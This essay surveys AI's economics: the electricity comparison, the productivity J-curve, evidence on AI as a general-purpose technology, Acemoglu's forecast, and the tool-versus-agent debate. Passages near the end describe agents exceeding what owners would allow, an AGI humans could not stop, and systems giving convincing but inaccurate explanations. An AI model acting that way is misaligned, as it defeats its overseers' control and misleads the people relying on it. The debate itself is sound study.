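Huang aimed the comparison at governments, saying at Davos on 21 January 2026 that "AI is infrastructure" and that every country should treat it like electricity or roads. *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* (Huang, 2026) describes this infrastructure as five layers, with energy at the bottom, followed by chips, data centres, models and applications. Huang wrote that the world had spent a few hundred billion dollars on it and still had trillions to spend. NVIDIA makes the chips in the second layer, so every government that accepts the argument is a potential customer.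 Quartz compared the lower layers to "national plumbing" and noted that each of them costs money.

According to Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO*, Huang had made a similar pitch at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, telling attendees that every country needs to own the production of its intelligence. In Altman's arrangement, by contrast, customers buy from a central supplier. American factories used both arrangements for electricity, generating most of their own power at first and later buying it from utilities.

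### Where the likeness holds

AI most clearly resembles electricity in its range of uses. Even in 2017, supervised learning could approve loans, filter email and plan delivery routes, much as electric motors could drive looms, lathes and printing presses.

AI and electricity also both depend on what the user connects to them. A household gets nothing from electric current without a lamp or other appliance. Huang thinks AI's economic value arises in the top layer, the applications, and Ng makes much the same point in his warning about open-source packages. The comparison is weaker for individuals, because anyone who can type can use a chatbot without buying another device. Huang called AI "the easiest software to use in history" and said it had reached nearly a billion people within two or three years.

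The supply of AI partly resembles that of electricity. Large data centres serve many customers over a network, as power stations do, and their cost favours big companies. But a trained model, unlike a power station, can be easily copied. Altman described it as "just a file of numbers", and anyone who has the file and suitable computers can run it. Huang wrote that most of the world's models are free, which makes Kelly's forecast of only two or three major providers look doubtful.

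### Where it fails

A kilowatt-hour is the same product whichever power station generated it, so grid operators can pool the output of many stations, and a customer can change supplier and keep the same refrigerator. Tokens are not interchangeable in this way. Altman himself said that they would come from bigger or smaller models, using more or less reasoning, at different prices.

Suppose two models check the same contract. One uses 2,000 tokens and misses a harmful clause, and the other uses 20,000 and finds it. The meter records ten times as much work for the second model, and it would record the same if the short answer had found the clause and the long one had missed it. Metering measures what the supplier's computers did, which is a reasonable basis for a bill, but not how much useful intelligence the customer received.

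Ng had run into this problem at Baidu. An engineer can specify a power supply by its voltage and frequency, but a product manager had no comparable figures for speech recognition, which might work well in a quiet room and badly in a car or café or with an unfamiliar accent. He had the manager collect about 10,000 recordings of the kind that mattered, to give the engineers a definite target.

When he advises governments, Huang also assumes that AI is not a uniform commodity. He wants countries to build their own AI because a model picks up the language and culture of the people whose data trained it. A country may want its own power stations for security, but the electricity they produce is the same as any it could import.

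Electricity also has no behaviour of its own. It can kill, but engineers can calculate how, and a fuse works regardless of what the power is used for. A spam filter is nearly as passive, so Ng's comparison fit better in 2017 than it did later. In 2026 Altman described models that might run constantly in the background or use millions of dollars' worth of computing on a single problem. He had met founders in India who hoped to write one prompt that would produce their company's software, customer support and legal work while they went on holiday.

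A system with that much freedom can misunderstand its instructions or carry them out in ways its owner would have forbidden. Its supplier has to test how each model acts and test again whenever the model changes. People who hold the superintelligence view expect AI to become an agent far more capable than its makers, and they treat this difference from electricity as decisive. Fire is a slightly better match because it can spread when no one is watching, but it has no task to complete and cannot choose another method when someone blocks the first.

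## The productivity paradox and the argument from implementation lags, 2017 to 2021

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, the economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2017) asked why productivity was growing so slowly while AI was improving so fast. Drawing on the history of electricity, they concluded that a major technology raises productivity only after a delay, because firms first have to develop the processes and skills that go with it. The details below come from the lightly revised book chapter, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019).

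### The slowdown they set out to explain

The technology looked impressive. The error rate of software labelling photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, had fallen from more than 30% in 2010 to less than 5% in 2016, roughly the human rate. Investment in private AI companies had grown from $589 million in 2012 to over $5 billion in 2016.

Labour productivity growth in the United States fell from 2.8% a year between 1995 and 2004 to 1.3% a year between 2005 and 2016. Growth also slowed in 28 of the 29 other countries for which the OECD had compiled figures, from an average of 2.3% a year to 1.1%. The financial crisis does not account for the slowdown, which still appears in 28 of the 30 countries when 2008 and 2009 are left out.

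Some economists expected the slow growth to continue. Robert Gordon argued that the faster growth of 1995 to 2004 had been a one-off and that low growth was normal. The Congressional Budget Office cut its ten-year forecast of American productivity growth from 1.8% a year to 1.5%, a change that would reduce annual output by almost $600 billion by the end of the ten years.

### Four explanations

In 1993, Erik Brynjolfsson offered four explanations for a similar paradox, the computer paradox. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) lists them as mismeasurement, lags, redistribution of profits and mismanagement. The 2017 list replaces mismanagement with the possibility that the technology is a disappointment.

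The **false hopes** explanation is that AI may matter less than its enthusiasts expect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues recalled that nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, and that in 1967 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. But they also calculated that if self-driving vehicles let 1.5 million American drivers do the work of 3.5 million, the private economy could produce the same output with 120 million workers instead of 122 million. Productivity would be 1.7% higher, which is about 0.17 percentage points a year over a decade. Replacing 60% of call-centre staff would add roughly another 1% in total. Together, these hypothetical gains would recover less than a fifth of the American productivity slowdown.

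The productivity gains may already exist but be missing from the statistics, because people spend hours on free services that barely count in GDP. Several studies using different data found that this could not explain most of the slowdown. The statistics also missed many benefits of earlier inventions, so mismeasurement can explain the slowdown only if it has grown.

**Concentrated gains.** A few firms may be collecting the benefits of AI while others waste effort trying to capture them. Two of the most profitable uses of AI at the time were targeting advertisements and trading financial assets, where one firm's gain is often another's loss. The gap between leading and average firms had also widened in many industries. But unequal gains still raise total productivity unless waste cancels them, and the economists saw no proof that the waste was large enough to do that.

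**Implementation lags.** The technology may be as good as it looks and the statistics broadly right, because using it well takes a long time. The economists found this the most convincing explanation, partly because it allows both the optimists and the pessimists to be right. Investors are judging future gains, which don't yet appear in statistics about the past.

An explanation can reconcile two observations without being true, and Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson offered two further kinds of evidence. One was a statistical test of whether a decade of slow growth predicts another. In American data since 1948, labour productivity growth in one decade explained only about 1% of the variation in growth in the next. The test is weaker than its 50 observations suggest, because they are overlapping ten-year averages from fewer than seven separate decades. And if past growth barely predicts future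 growth, a slow decade is no reason to expect either a slow decade or a fast one next.

### What takes so long

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used historical evidence. They distinguished two causes of delay. An economy needs time to accumulate enough of the new equipment to affect national totals, and more time to make the complementary investments that let firms use it well.

Computers illustrate both. They reached their long-run share of American business equipment, about 5%, only in the late 1980s, so Solow made his remark when they had barely become common. Inside firms, the productivity benefits of information technology were small after one year and peaked after about seven. Companies installing large planning systems almost always spent several times as much on training and redesigning their processes as on the hardware and software.

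Many firms never manage the change. Successful companies are organised around the old way of working and may not see the point of a new one. Established firms as a group contributed little to American productivity growth because losses at some offset gains at others. The economists remarked that technology advances "one company death at a time". On this account, the speed of adoption depends partly on how fast new firms can grow.

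The next table lists their figures and adds one for steam from Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, an article on the same research.

| Technology | What took time | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Steam | A rise in American productivity statistics | Nearly 50 years |
| Electric motors and combustion engines | Faster productivity growth | 25 years |
| Computers | Reaching their long-run share of equipment | More than 25 years after the integrated circuit |
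| Information technology in a firm | The largest productivity benefit | 7 years |
| Online shopping | Growth from 0.2% to nearly 10% of retail sales | 20 years |

The rows measure different things, so averaging them would not give a valid forecast. But they show that a single firm can adjust in years, while the whole economy takes decades.

To compare computers with electricity, the economists overlaid American labour productivity since 1970 on the figures for 1890 to 1940. Both series show about 25 years of slow growth, then a fast decade (1915 to 1924 and 1995 to 2004), then another slowdown. In the older series, growth recovered again, to 2.7% a year from 1933 to 1940. The economists took this as a sign that gains from one technology can arrive in waves, and that AI might bring a second wave for computing.

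This parallel is looser than David's. It combines electricity with the internal combustion engine and covers the whole economy, so 1924 to 1929 count as slow years even though manufacturing was in its best decade. It also does not show that electricity caused the recovery of the 1930s. Estimates by Bakker and colleagues suggest that growth in this period came from many sources.

### The productivity J-curve

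The same three economists also argued that complementary investment distorts productivity statistics. They called the resulting pattern the *productivity J-curve*, after a suggestion by the economist Larry Summers. Measured productivity first dips below its true level and later rises above it.

The distortion comes from *growth accounting*, the method by which economists calculate total factor productivity. Write g(Y) for the growth rate of measured output, g(K) for that of ordinary capital and g(L) for that of labour. The weights *a* and *b* are what the economy pays for capital and labour, as shares of output. Then:

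measured productivity growth = g(Y) − *a*·g(K) − *b*·g(L)

Now suppose firms also build up something the statistics leave out, such as new routines, retrained staff or well-organised data. Call the existing stock of it U and this year's addition I. The addition is something the economy has produced, so it belongs with output. The stock is something firms use in production, so it belongs with the inputs. With *i* and *u* as their weights:

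actual productivity growth = g(Y) + *i*·g(I) − *a*·g(K) − *b*·g(L) − *u*·g(U)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the error:

measured − actual = *u*·g(U) − *i*·g(I)

When firms first adopt a technology, they add to the hidden stock at a rapidly increasing rate but have little of it to use, so the statistics understate productivity growth. Later the additions level off while firms draw on a large stock, and the statistics overstate productivity growth. The error disappears once neither the additions nor the stock is growing. In the economists' numerical illustration, understatement turns into overstatement after three or four years, while hidden investment is still rising.

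Suppose a firm has 100 units of effort, each of which normally makes one unit of goods. In the first period it moves 5 units from making goods to reorganising the work. In the second, all 100 units go to making goods, and the new arrangements add 6 units of output before they become obsolete.

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Effort spent making goods | 95 | 100 |
| Effort spent reorganising | 5 | 0 |
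| Goods sold | 95 | 106 |
| Value of reorganisation produced | 5 | 0 |
| Value of reorganisation used up | 0 | 6 |
| Measured productivity | 95 ÷ 100 = 0.95 | 106 ÷ 100 = 1.06 |
| Actual productivity | (95 + 5) ÷ 100 = 1.00 | 106 ÷ (100 + 6) = 1.00 |

The firm's efficiency never changed, but an accountant who sees only effort and goods concludes that it fell by 5% and then jumped by almost 12%. The firm spent some effort on an asset and then used it. The 6 extra units are real, but they are the return on that investment, and the accounts wrongly record them as a gain in efficiency.

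How much this matters depends on the size of firms' unmeasured investment, and the evidence is that for computers it was large. Each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $10 of a firm's market value, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues read as a sign of large hidden assets. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) estimated that correcting for the hidden investment linked to computer hardware and software would put American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 about 16% above the official level. That inference depends on share prices being a fair guide to what firms have built, which they may not be, because investors can overpay.

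AI investment was small in 2017. The chapter cites an estimate that companies had put $80 billion into self-driving vehicles in about three years and had sold consumers almost nothing. If all of that had gone on labour, it would have lowered measured productivity growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, compared with an actual fall of 1.5 points. The slowdown had also begun around 2005, well before the AI boom. AI investment therefore can't explain it, but the lag argument depends only on the more modest point that low growth in 2017 was not evidence against AI.

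The argument from implementation lags is hard to refute in the short run, because productivity statistics would be poor whether the hopes for AI were false or the gains were only delayed. In November 2022, Syverson (2022) was still showing slides of a productivity slowdown that was more than 15 years old and had affected 27 of 32 OECD countries. If the lag were 25 years from 2017, the figures could remain disappointing until 2042.

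### AI in American factories

Testing the theory directly requires data on individual firms. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau on surveys of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Brynjolfsson, one of the theory's inventors, is a co-author. The AI they studied was mostly machine vision, forecasting and similar software from before the spread of chatbots. About 23% of plants used at least some of it in 2021.

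AI adoption was associated with worse performance at first. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after adjusting for many other plant characteristics. A second method, designed to isolate the effect of AI, produced an estimated loss of about 44%. That figure applies to plants whose decision to adopt depended on whether they had the expertise, and McElheran and colleagues caution that it does not describe digitally advanced companies.

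These losses differ from the ones in the J-curve formula, where the firm is as productive as before and the apparent loss is an accounting error. In the factories, adopters kept more half-finished goods in stock, bought more robots and shed workers, and their profits fell. The study attributes the dip mainly to disruption. At older plants, about half the loss was associated with abandoning management routines that had worked, such as tracking problems on the factory floor and reviewing performance regularly.

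Many of the adopters grew later. Among younger plants, greater use of AI was associated with labour productivity growth about 2% higher between 2017 and 2021. Across firms of all ages, it was associated with a 0.8% rise in employment over four years, while employment in the sector fell by 1.5%. Both results exclude adopters that did not survive the dip. The surveys also don't record when each plant began using AI, and the performance data end in 2022, so the study doesn't show when a typical adopter breaks even.

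The abstract of the Census Bureau working paper claims "causal evidence" of a J-curve, but the abstract of the December 2025 draft does not. There is good evidence that adopting AI can disrupt a factory, but weaker evidence that the disruption leads to the later growth.

A companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), suggests a different reason for slow adoption. The barriers plants mentioned most often were cost and having no applicable use for AI, followed by lack of expertise. The paper emphasises organisational readiness because a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI. But a manager who sees no use for AI may be right, in which case the plant has to wait for a better product and reorganising faster would not help.

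### Point, application and system solutions

In *Power and Prediction* (2022), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb distinguished three ways of using a new technology by how much else has to change. A *point solution* improves an existing step, and an *application solution* makes a new step possible. Neither requires changes to other steps. A *system solution* is worthwhile only if other steps change too.

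The textile mill at Taftville adopted a point solution when it replaced its engines with motors. A machine with its own built-in motor was an application solution, because an owner could install it without changing the rest of the factory. The system solution was a plant with its machines arranged in the order of the work.

Software that flags suspicious card payments is a point solution, because the same staff still check the payments in the same way. If software could diagnose common illnesses reliably enough, pharmacists could treat patients who now see a doctor. A health service could gain far more from this, but it would have to change training, licensing, insurance and pay, and some doctors would lose income and authority. People who would lose from such a change have reason to delay it, even when it would benefit everyone else.

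The distinction explains how AI can be widely used without much effect on productivity, since most users may have adopted only point solutions. It doesn't show how large the gains from redesigned systems will be, which will become clear only when someone has built one.

### The argument in premises

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors were defending optimism. They wanted to show that poor statistics were compatible with large gains to come. The same reasoning later supported a forecast of slow change, the slow-diffusion assumption, and for that purpose it needs three premises:

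1. Large gains from AI require people to reorganise work.
2. People and firms do the reorganising, at their own pace.
3. AI does not do the reorganising itself.

If all three hold, and the pace is similar to that of earlier technologies, the large effects of AI will take decades no matter how quickly the models improve.

The history of electric motors and computers supports the first premise well, and the manufacturing study points the same way. McElheran told MIT Sloan that "AI isn't plug-and-play". However, the premise concerns the largest gains, and some useful gains need much less. The call-centre estimate, for example, assumes only that software answers most of the calls.

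The second premise is true of every earlier case, since only people could redesign a factory. How quickly they must do it is an open question. Once others had worked out how to electrify factories, Japan did it faster than the United States had, and newer plants seem to adapt to AI more easily than older ones. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) suggests that people may also have to agree first on a useful way of thinking about AI, much as managers had to realize that electric motors let them change the factory layout. If this conjecture is right, better examples would shorten the delay. Those who describe AI as a workforce reject the second premise, because they expect employers to hire AI without redesigning anything.

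The third premise is an assumption that the history can't support, because a dynamo could not draw up a floor plan, retrain a foreman or write the software for a new production line. The premise did not need defending in 2017, because the AI of the time labelled images and recognised speech. Yet Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted that machine learning systems, unlike earlier technologies, improve with more data and can copy a skill from one machine to others over a network. Both features could make some complementary investments cheaper, though neither amounts to reorganising a company. Critics of the normal-technology thesis later directed much of their case at the third premise.

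## Testing whether AI is a general-purpose technology, 2018 to 2024

The argument from implementation lags relies on AI being a general-purpose technology, like steam and electricity. Manuel Trajtenberg, who had helped define that category in the 1990s, treated this as a "presumption" in *AI as the next GPT* (Trajtenberg, 2017). He offered no data for it and referred readers to another paper from the same conference. He was more interested in the politics of disruption. Earlier general-purpose technologies had destroyed occupations and created others, but many of his colleagues expected AI to do most of the new work as well. He therefore wanted governments to encourage "human-enhancing" inventions, such as robots that make surgeons more precise, over "human-replacing" ones.

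Over the next six years, economists looked for evidence in research papers, job advertisements and descriptions of everyday work.

### Papers and patents

Trajtenberg relied on *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019), which made two claims about deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. The first was that it might be a general-purpose technology. The second was that it might also be "the invention of a method of inventing", a phrase the economist Zvi Griliches used for hybrid corn, which he studied in the 1950s, because breeders could use hybridisation to produce a new variety for each locality. Lenses had a similar history, improving people's sight as spectacles but mattering more to science as microscopes and telescopes.

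Cockburn and colleagues treated the two properties as independent:

| | Narrow range of uses | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Not a method of invention** | Industrial robots | Robots that sense and react, such as self-driving vehicles |
| **Method of invention** | Software for analysing brain scans | Deep learning |

To test the idea, they collected 95,840 papers on AI published from 1990 to 2015 and 13,615 American patents granted from 1990 to 2014. They used keywords to sort the papers and patents into learning systems, robotics and symbolic systems, which apply logical rules to symbols that represent concepts. If learning systems were becoming a general-purpose technology, papers about them should have spread from computer science into other fields faster than papers about the other two.

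Learning papers became more common in applied fields, especially after 2009. Within seven years their number in those fields more than doubled, and they made up just under half of all AI papers. Between 2004–2006 and 2013–2015, the number of learning papers rose from 231 to 516 in medicine and from 271 to 970 in neurology, but stayed at about 415 in mathematics.

The patents gave weaker support. Robotics accounted for about 40% of them and learning for 28%. Of all the AI patents, 71% concerned computer hardware and software. Cockburn and colleagues thought patents might catch up once examiners had processed recent applications. The keywords also blurred the categories. "Decision-making" counted as learning, "computer vision" as robotics and "natural language processing" as symbolic systems, although deep learning was changing both vision and language processing.

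The evidence that AI is a method of invention was even weaker. A growing number of medical papers mentioned neural networks, which shows that researchers were trying them, but not that they led to more discoveries. The chapter's main example was Atomwise, a company that used neural networks to predict which molecules might work as drugs, but no drug found this way had yet reached the market. If AI is a method of invention, though, electricity is a less reliable guide to the pace of change. Engineers had to work out how to redesign factories around the electric motor without the motor's help, but AI could help them with that kind of design work.

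### Job advertisements

Patents record inventions but provide little evidence of what firms use. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, added that the usual patent measures require about a decade of later citations, which is too late to be of much use to managers. They also complained that people were calling blockchain, 3D printing and many other technologies general-purpose merely because interest in them was widespread.

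They turned to job advertisements, reasoning that a firm planning to use a technology has to hire people who understand it. Their data covered 2010 to 2019 and came from Burning Glass Technologies, which collected postings from more than 40,000 online job boards. They used four measures to compare 21 technologies that had appeared on the "hype cycle", the consultancy Gartner's chart of fashionable technologies.

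| Characteristic | What they measured |
|---|---|
| Wide use | How evenly advertisements mentioning the technology were spread across industries |
| Continuing improvement | The number of research jobs mentioning it |
| Continuing improvement | The share of its advertisements that were for research jobs |
| Innovation in the sectors using it | How evenly those research jobs were spread across industries |

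For evenness they used the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, which is zero when the spread is perfectly even.

Machine learning and related skills, such as data science, data mining and natural language processing, ranked at or near the top on all four measures. The method's results agreed closely with an existing measure based on patents and helped to predict changes in it. By 2019 the machine-learning group also looked more general-purpose than telecommunications, which other researchers had already classed as a general-purpose technology, though telecommunications was an older technology by then.

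The result is a ranking of 21 technologies, and one of them would come first even if none were general-purpose. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledged that they had no threshold for counting a technology as general-purpose. Their measures of improvement also include firms' demand for research staff, which reflects effort more than progress. They therefore concluded only that machine learning was "relatively likely" to be general-purpose.

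### From a list of tasks to a share of workers

After ChatGPT appeared, researchers narrowed the question from machine learning to large language models. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) examined the tasks that make up American jobs to estimate each job's *exposure*, meaning how much of it a language model could speed up. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, whose models they were assessing.

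1. **List the tasks.** O\*NET, a database of American occupations, lists 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. One of them is cashing cheques for a casino's customers.
2. **Rate each task.** Raters judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs, without a loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about. They marked the task E1 if the model alone could do this, E2 if it would need additional software, and E0 otherwise. People and GPT-4 made separate sets of ratings.
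3. **Score each occupation.** A score called alpha counts only the E1 tasks. Beta adds half of the E2 tasks, because someone still has to build the software, and zeta adds all of them.
4. **Count the workers.** Government employment figures show how many people work in occupations above a chosen score.

Suppose a made-up occupation has ten equally important tasks: two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0. Alpha is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. Beta is (2 + half of 4) ÷ 10, or 40%, and zeta is (2 + 4) ÷ 10, or 60%. Workers in this job count as having at least half their tasks exposed under zeta, but not under beta.

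The best-known results use beta. About 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. In the human ratings, the share of workers in occupations with at least half exposed was 3% under alpha and 49% under zeta. Occupations that need little preparation, such as dishwashing, had an average beta of about 6%, compared with about 50% for those that usually require a bachelor's degree.

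Eloundou and colleagues concluded that language models have all three characteristics of a general-purpose technology. They cited earlier research to show that the models were improving and used the exposure scores to argue that they were pervasive. Their evidence for complementary innovation was the gap between alpha and zeta, which averaged 32 percentage points in the human ratings and 42 in GPT-4's. That gap represents software the raters thought somebody could build, so it shows room for further invention, much of which had yet to happen.

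### What exposure does not measure

An exposure score does not predict whether or when anyone will use AI for a task. A firm may find it too expensive, the law may require a person, or customers may object. Eloundou and colleagues declined to forecast how quickly models would develop or firms would adopt them. The score also does not distinguish a tool that helps a worker from one that replaces her.

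The exposure score does not measure how well AI would do a task either. The raters worked from written descriptions, and nobody timed workers with and without the model. Most of the human raters had experience judging OpenAI's models but not experience of the occupations concerned. GPT-4 rated mathematicians as 100% exposed even under alpha, the strictest score. Some task descriptions were also too general. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both an online merchant, who can do it entirely by computer, and a casino cashier, who handles the money.

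People and GPT-4 agreed on about 81% of tasks when judging whether the model alone would be enough. That is not much higher than the roughly 75% expected by chance, since both put only about 15% of tasks in that group. Their scores for whole occupations agreed more closely.

None of the tests measured how long the benefits would take to arrive. But Overcoming Bias' *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* argued that AI, as a general-purpose technology, would spread slowly, as steam, electricity and personal computers had. Eloundou and colleagues also expected the need for complementary inventions to slow adoption at first, but they thought language models might eventually speed it up by helping to build the software that makes them useful. In that case AI would do some of the reorganising itself, contrary to an assumption of the slow-diffusion argument.

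### Acemoglu's calculation

Exposure scores soon became an input to economic forecasts. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu used them to make one of the most cautious of these. The paper relied on a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the gain in total factor productivity from cheaper tasks equals those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving on them. For example, if tasks worth a tenth of the economy become 20% cheaper, productivity rises by 2%.

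| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of the economy | 20% |
| Share of exposed tasks that firms can profitably give to AI within ten years | 23% |
| **Tasks affected** | 20% × 23% = **4.6%** |
| Saving in labour costs on an affected task | 27% |
| Labour's share of costs where tasks are exposed | 53.5% |
| **Saving in total costs** | 27% × 53.5% = **14.4%** |
| **Gain in total factor productivity over ten years** | 4.6% × 14.4% = **0.66%** |

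Acemoglu took the 20% from Eloundou and colleagues' data, using GPT-4's ratings and weighting each occupation by its wages. He counted a task only if AI could affect more than half of its activities. The 27% is the average result of two experiments, one in which ChatGPT made short writing tasks 40% faster and one in which an AI assistant made customer-service staff about 14% faster. He left out a third, in which programmers finished a standard exercise 55.8% faster with GitHub Copilot, because the tool had been trained on many similar examples. Including it raises his overall estimate to 0.89%.

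He then lowered the estimate, because he thought the experiments had tested easy tasks. A model can learn to transcribe or classify from clear examples of success, but the right way to advise a client or care for a patient depends on context and may never be obvious. He estimated that 73% of the exposed work was easy and assumed a labour saving of 7% on the rest, which reduced the gain to 0.53%.

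According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, American productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947. At that rate, the 0.66% gain that Acemoglu estimated for a whole decade would take roughly four months. He expected GDP to rise more than productivity because firms would also invest in equipment, but his main estimates were still only 0.93% to 1.16% over ten years.

Implementation lags have little effect on this calculation. Acemoglu mentioned the J-curve and the very low rate of business investment in AI as reasons why even 0.66% was probably too high, but he didn't adjust the figure for either. His forecast is small mainly because he expected AI to do a small part of the economy's work somewhat more cheaply.

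### Why other forecasts were larger

Acemoglu contrasted his figure with a 2023 forecast by Goldman Sachs, which expected AI to raise world GDP by 7% and American productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year over a decade. Under his formula, if firms could profitably use AI for all the exposed tasks instead of 23% of them, the productivity gain would be 20% × 14.4%, or about 2.9%. By his conversion, that would raise GDP by about 5%, most of the way to the 7% Goldman Sachs expected for the world. The share of tasks affected is therefore the most important input, as Acemoglu said.

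The 23% is also one of his least certain numbers. It comes from a study of computer vision, and he applied it to all AI because he had no comparable figure for language models. Computer vision often needs cameras and a system adapted to one workplace, while a clerk can open a chatbot in a browser, so the true share for language models could be much higher. But a chatbot may be too unreliable for the task, which would lower the share.

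Even the full 20% would not produce Goldman Sachs's forecast for the United States. An extra 1.5 points a year adds up to about 16% over ten years, and on Acemoglu's assumptions AI would have to affect nearly two-thirds of the economy's tasks to have that effect. Reaching the forecast would require larger savings per task or gains that his formula omits, such as those from new kinds of work. He accepted that new tasks could raise productivity considerably, but warned that some, such as making deepfakes or manipulative advertisements, would add to GDP while leaving people worse off.

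He also excluded AI's effect on scientific research, the possibility that most interested Cockburn and colleagues, because he thought large scientific advances from AI were unlikely within ten years. Economists who modelled the automation of nearly all work estimated far higher growth rates.

Acemoglu's April 2024 draft put the maximum gain at 0.71% over the decade, or about 0.07 points a year. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a Marginal Revolution post on the draft, the blogger thought a gain of 0.71 points a year was plausible, ten times Acemoglu's figure.

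In June 2026 Acemoglu still expected a gain of roughly 0.55% over a decade, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which matches the lower estimate in his 2024 draft. The writing experiment behind that estimate used ChatGPT-3.5, and the exposure ratings came from an early version of GPT-4. By 2026 companies were selling agents that could carry out some software tasks lasting hours, so the share of tasks affected and the saving on each needed to be measured again.

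## How the ordinary-technology view and the superintelligence view became opposites, 2012 to 2023

Acemoglu and the other economists who forecast AI's effect on output assumed that people would decide what to do with AI. Philanthropists and AI theorists began a separate debate about whether that would remain true.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that warned of catastrophe from AI. As Karnofsky (2012) summarised its argument, somebody might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way, within 20 to 100 years. The machine would probably have a *utility function*, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and would reshape the world to get the highest score. People would be unable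 to stop it, so its designers would have to choose the right rule before switching it on.

### Could advanced AI remain a tool?

Karnofsky thought this plan had a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He wanted to build advanced AI as a tool like Google Maps instead.

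A tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action scores best on some measure, given the data available. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to the user, with its likely consequences and the alternatives, and lets her decide. Google Maps can recommend a bad route by mistake, but nothing in its design would lead it to trick a driver into taking one. Karnofsky believed programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all existing software, and he expected the same of AGI, though with less confidence.

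He expected a tool of this kind to be "extraordinarily useful", and perhaps even able to help people design a safe agent.

Some people had told Karnofsky that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code and would therefore be an agent. He replied that such a process could stop after a set number of rounds and deliver a better tool. He also answered the objection that a program must act to gather data, saying it could work from the data it had and recommend what else to collect. The objection that somebody racing for power would build an agent anyway was harder to answer. He thought that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of safe design, so the remedy was security against such people.

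### Why tools might become agents

Critics doubted that a system that shows people a plan is much safer than one that carries it out. When a chess computer recommends a move, the full reason may be a search through billions of positions, which no player can check. Someone who asked a far more capable system for a cancer drug might have to take the answer on trust. Telling the system to give convincing explanations doesn't solve this, because the most convincing explanation may not be the most accurate.

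Critics also pointed out that much software already acts without a person approving each action. Software in a car adjusts the fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders in microseconds.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, makes the economic case more fully. If human approval takes up half the time a trading firm needs for each decision, faster software can at most double the speed of its decisions until the firm removes the approval step. Computer-assisted chess changed in a similar way. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own errors, including misplaced mouse clicks.

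The essay also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which examples to study, how long to work on a problem and when to consult a database should learn more from the same resources than a system that cannot. An agent can also always limit itself to giving advice, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool.

That last step assumes the agent has learned when not to act, and a cautious owner would most need to know whether it has. It also compares the systems only on performance, though a hospital may prefer a weaker one that can only make suggestions. The essay accepts that law and the fear of rare disasters could slow the move to agents.

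Later developments partly supported each side. Engineers can still separate advice from action by changing the software around a language model. But companies also built agents, as the essay had predicted. The boundary proved less firm than the Google Maps example suggests, because GPT-3 could imitate an agent even though OpenAI had trained it only to predict text.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) questioned whether general intelligence had to belong to a single system and proposed a model he called *comprehensive AI services*. One service might translate documents, another design chips and another test software, and together they would cover almost any task. The collection counts as general because one of its services is developing new services. When a client needs something that doesn't exist, the development services interpret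 the request, suggest a design, ask for clarification, and build and test the product. In a talk at EA Global (2018), an effective altruism conference, Drexler said that "comprehensive" conveyed what "general" means in AGI without implying an agent.

Drexler used translation as an example of great knowledge with a limited aim. An excellent translation program might need to know history, chemistry and psychology, but each job begins with one text and ends with another, and training for quality and efficiency would favour spending computation on that job alone. Drexler thought people expected something more like a scheming mind because they were picturing a human expert, who learns while working. A company can instead train a program, freeze it and distribute fixed copies, then pool the experience of all the copies to train the next version.

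In this model, agents are products that people order for a purpose. They do not drive progress, and Drexler saw little reason to build an agent that kept transforming itself.

Drexler's model allows for rapid progress. If AI can speed up any human task, it can speed up every task in AI research, and each improvement helps with the next. Drexler considered this the most direct route to an "intelligence explosion", and it does not require a system that rewrites itself. He expected basic research to run quickly with little supervision, while people guided the development of applications. This weakens the argument from implementation lags, which assumes that AI does not do the reorganising itself. In his model, AI services could consult a firm's staff, write its software and test the result without any agent having goals of its own.

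Under this model, Drexler still expected crime, accidents and economic disruption, sooner than most people thought and perhaps in more acute forms. He also accepted that AI services could help someone build a dangerous agent.

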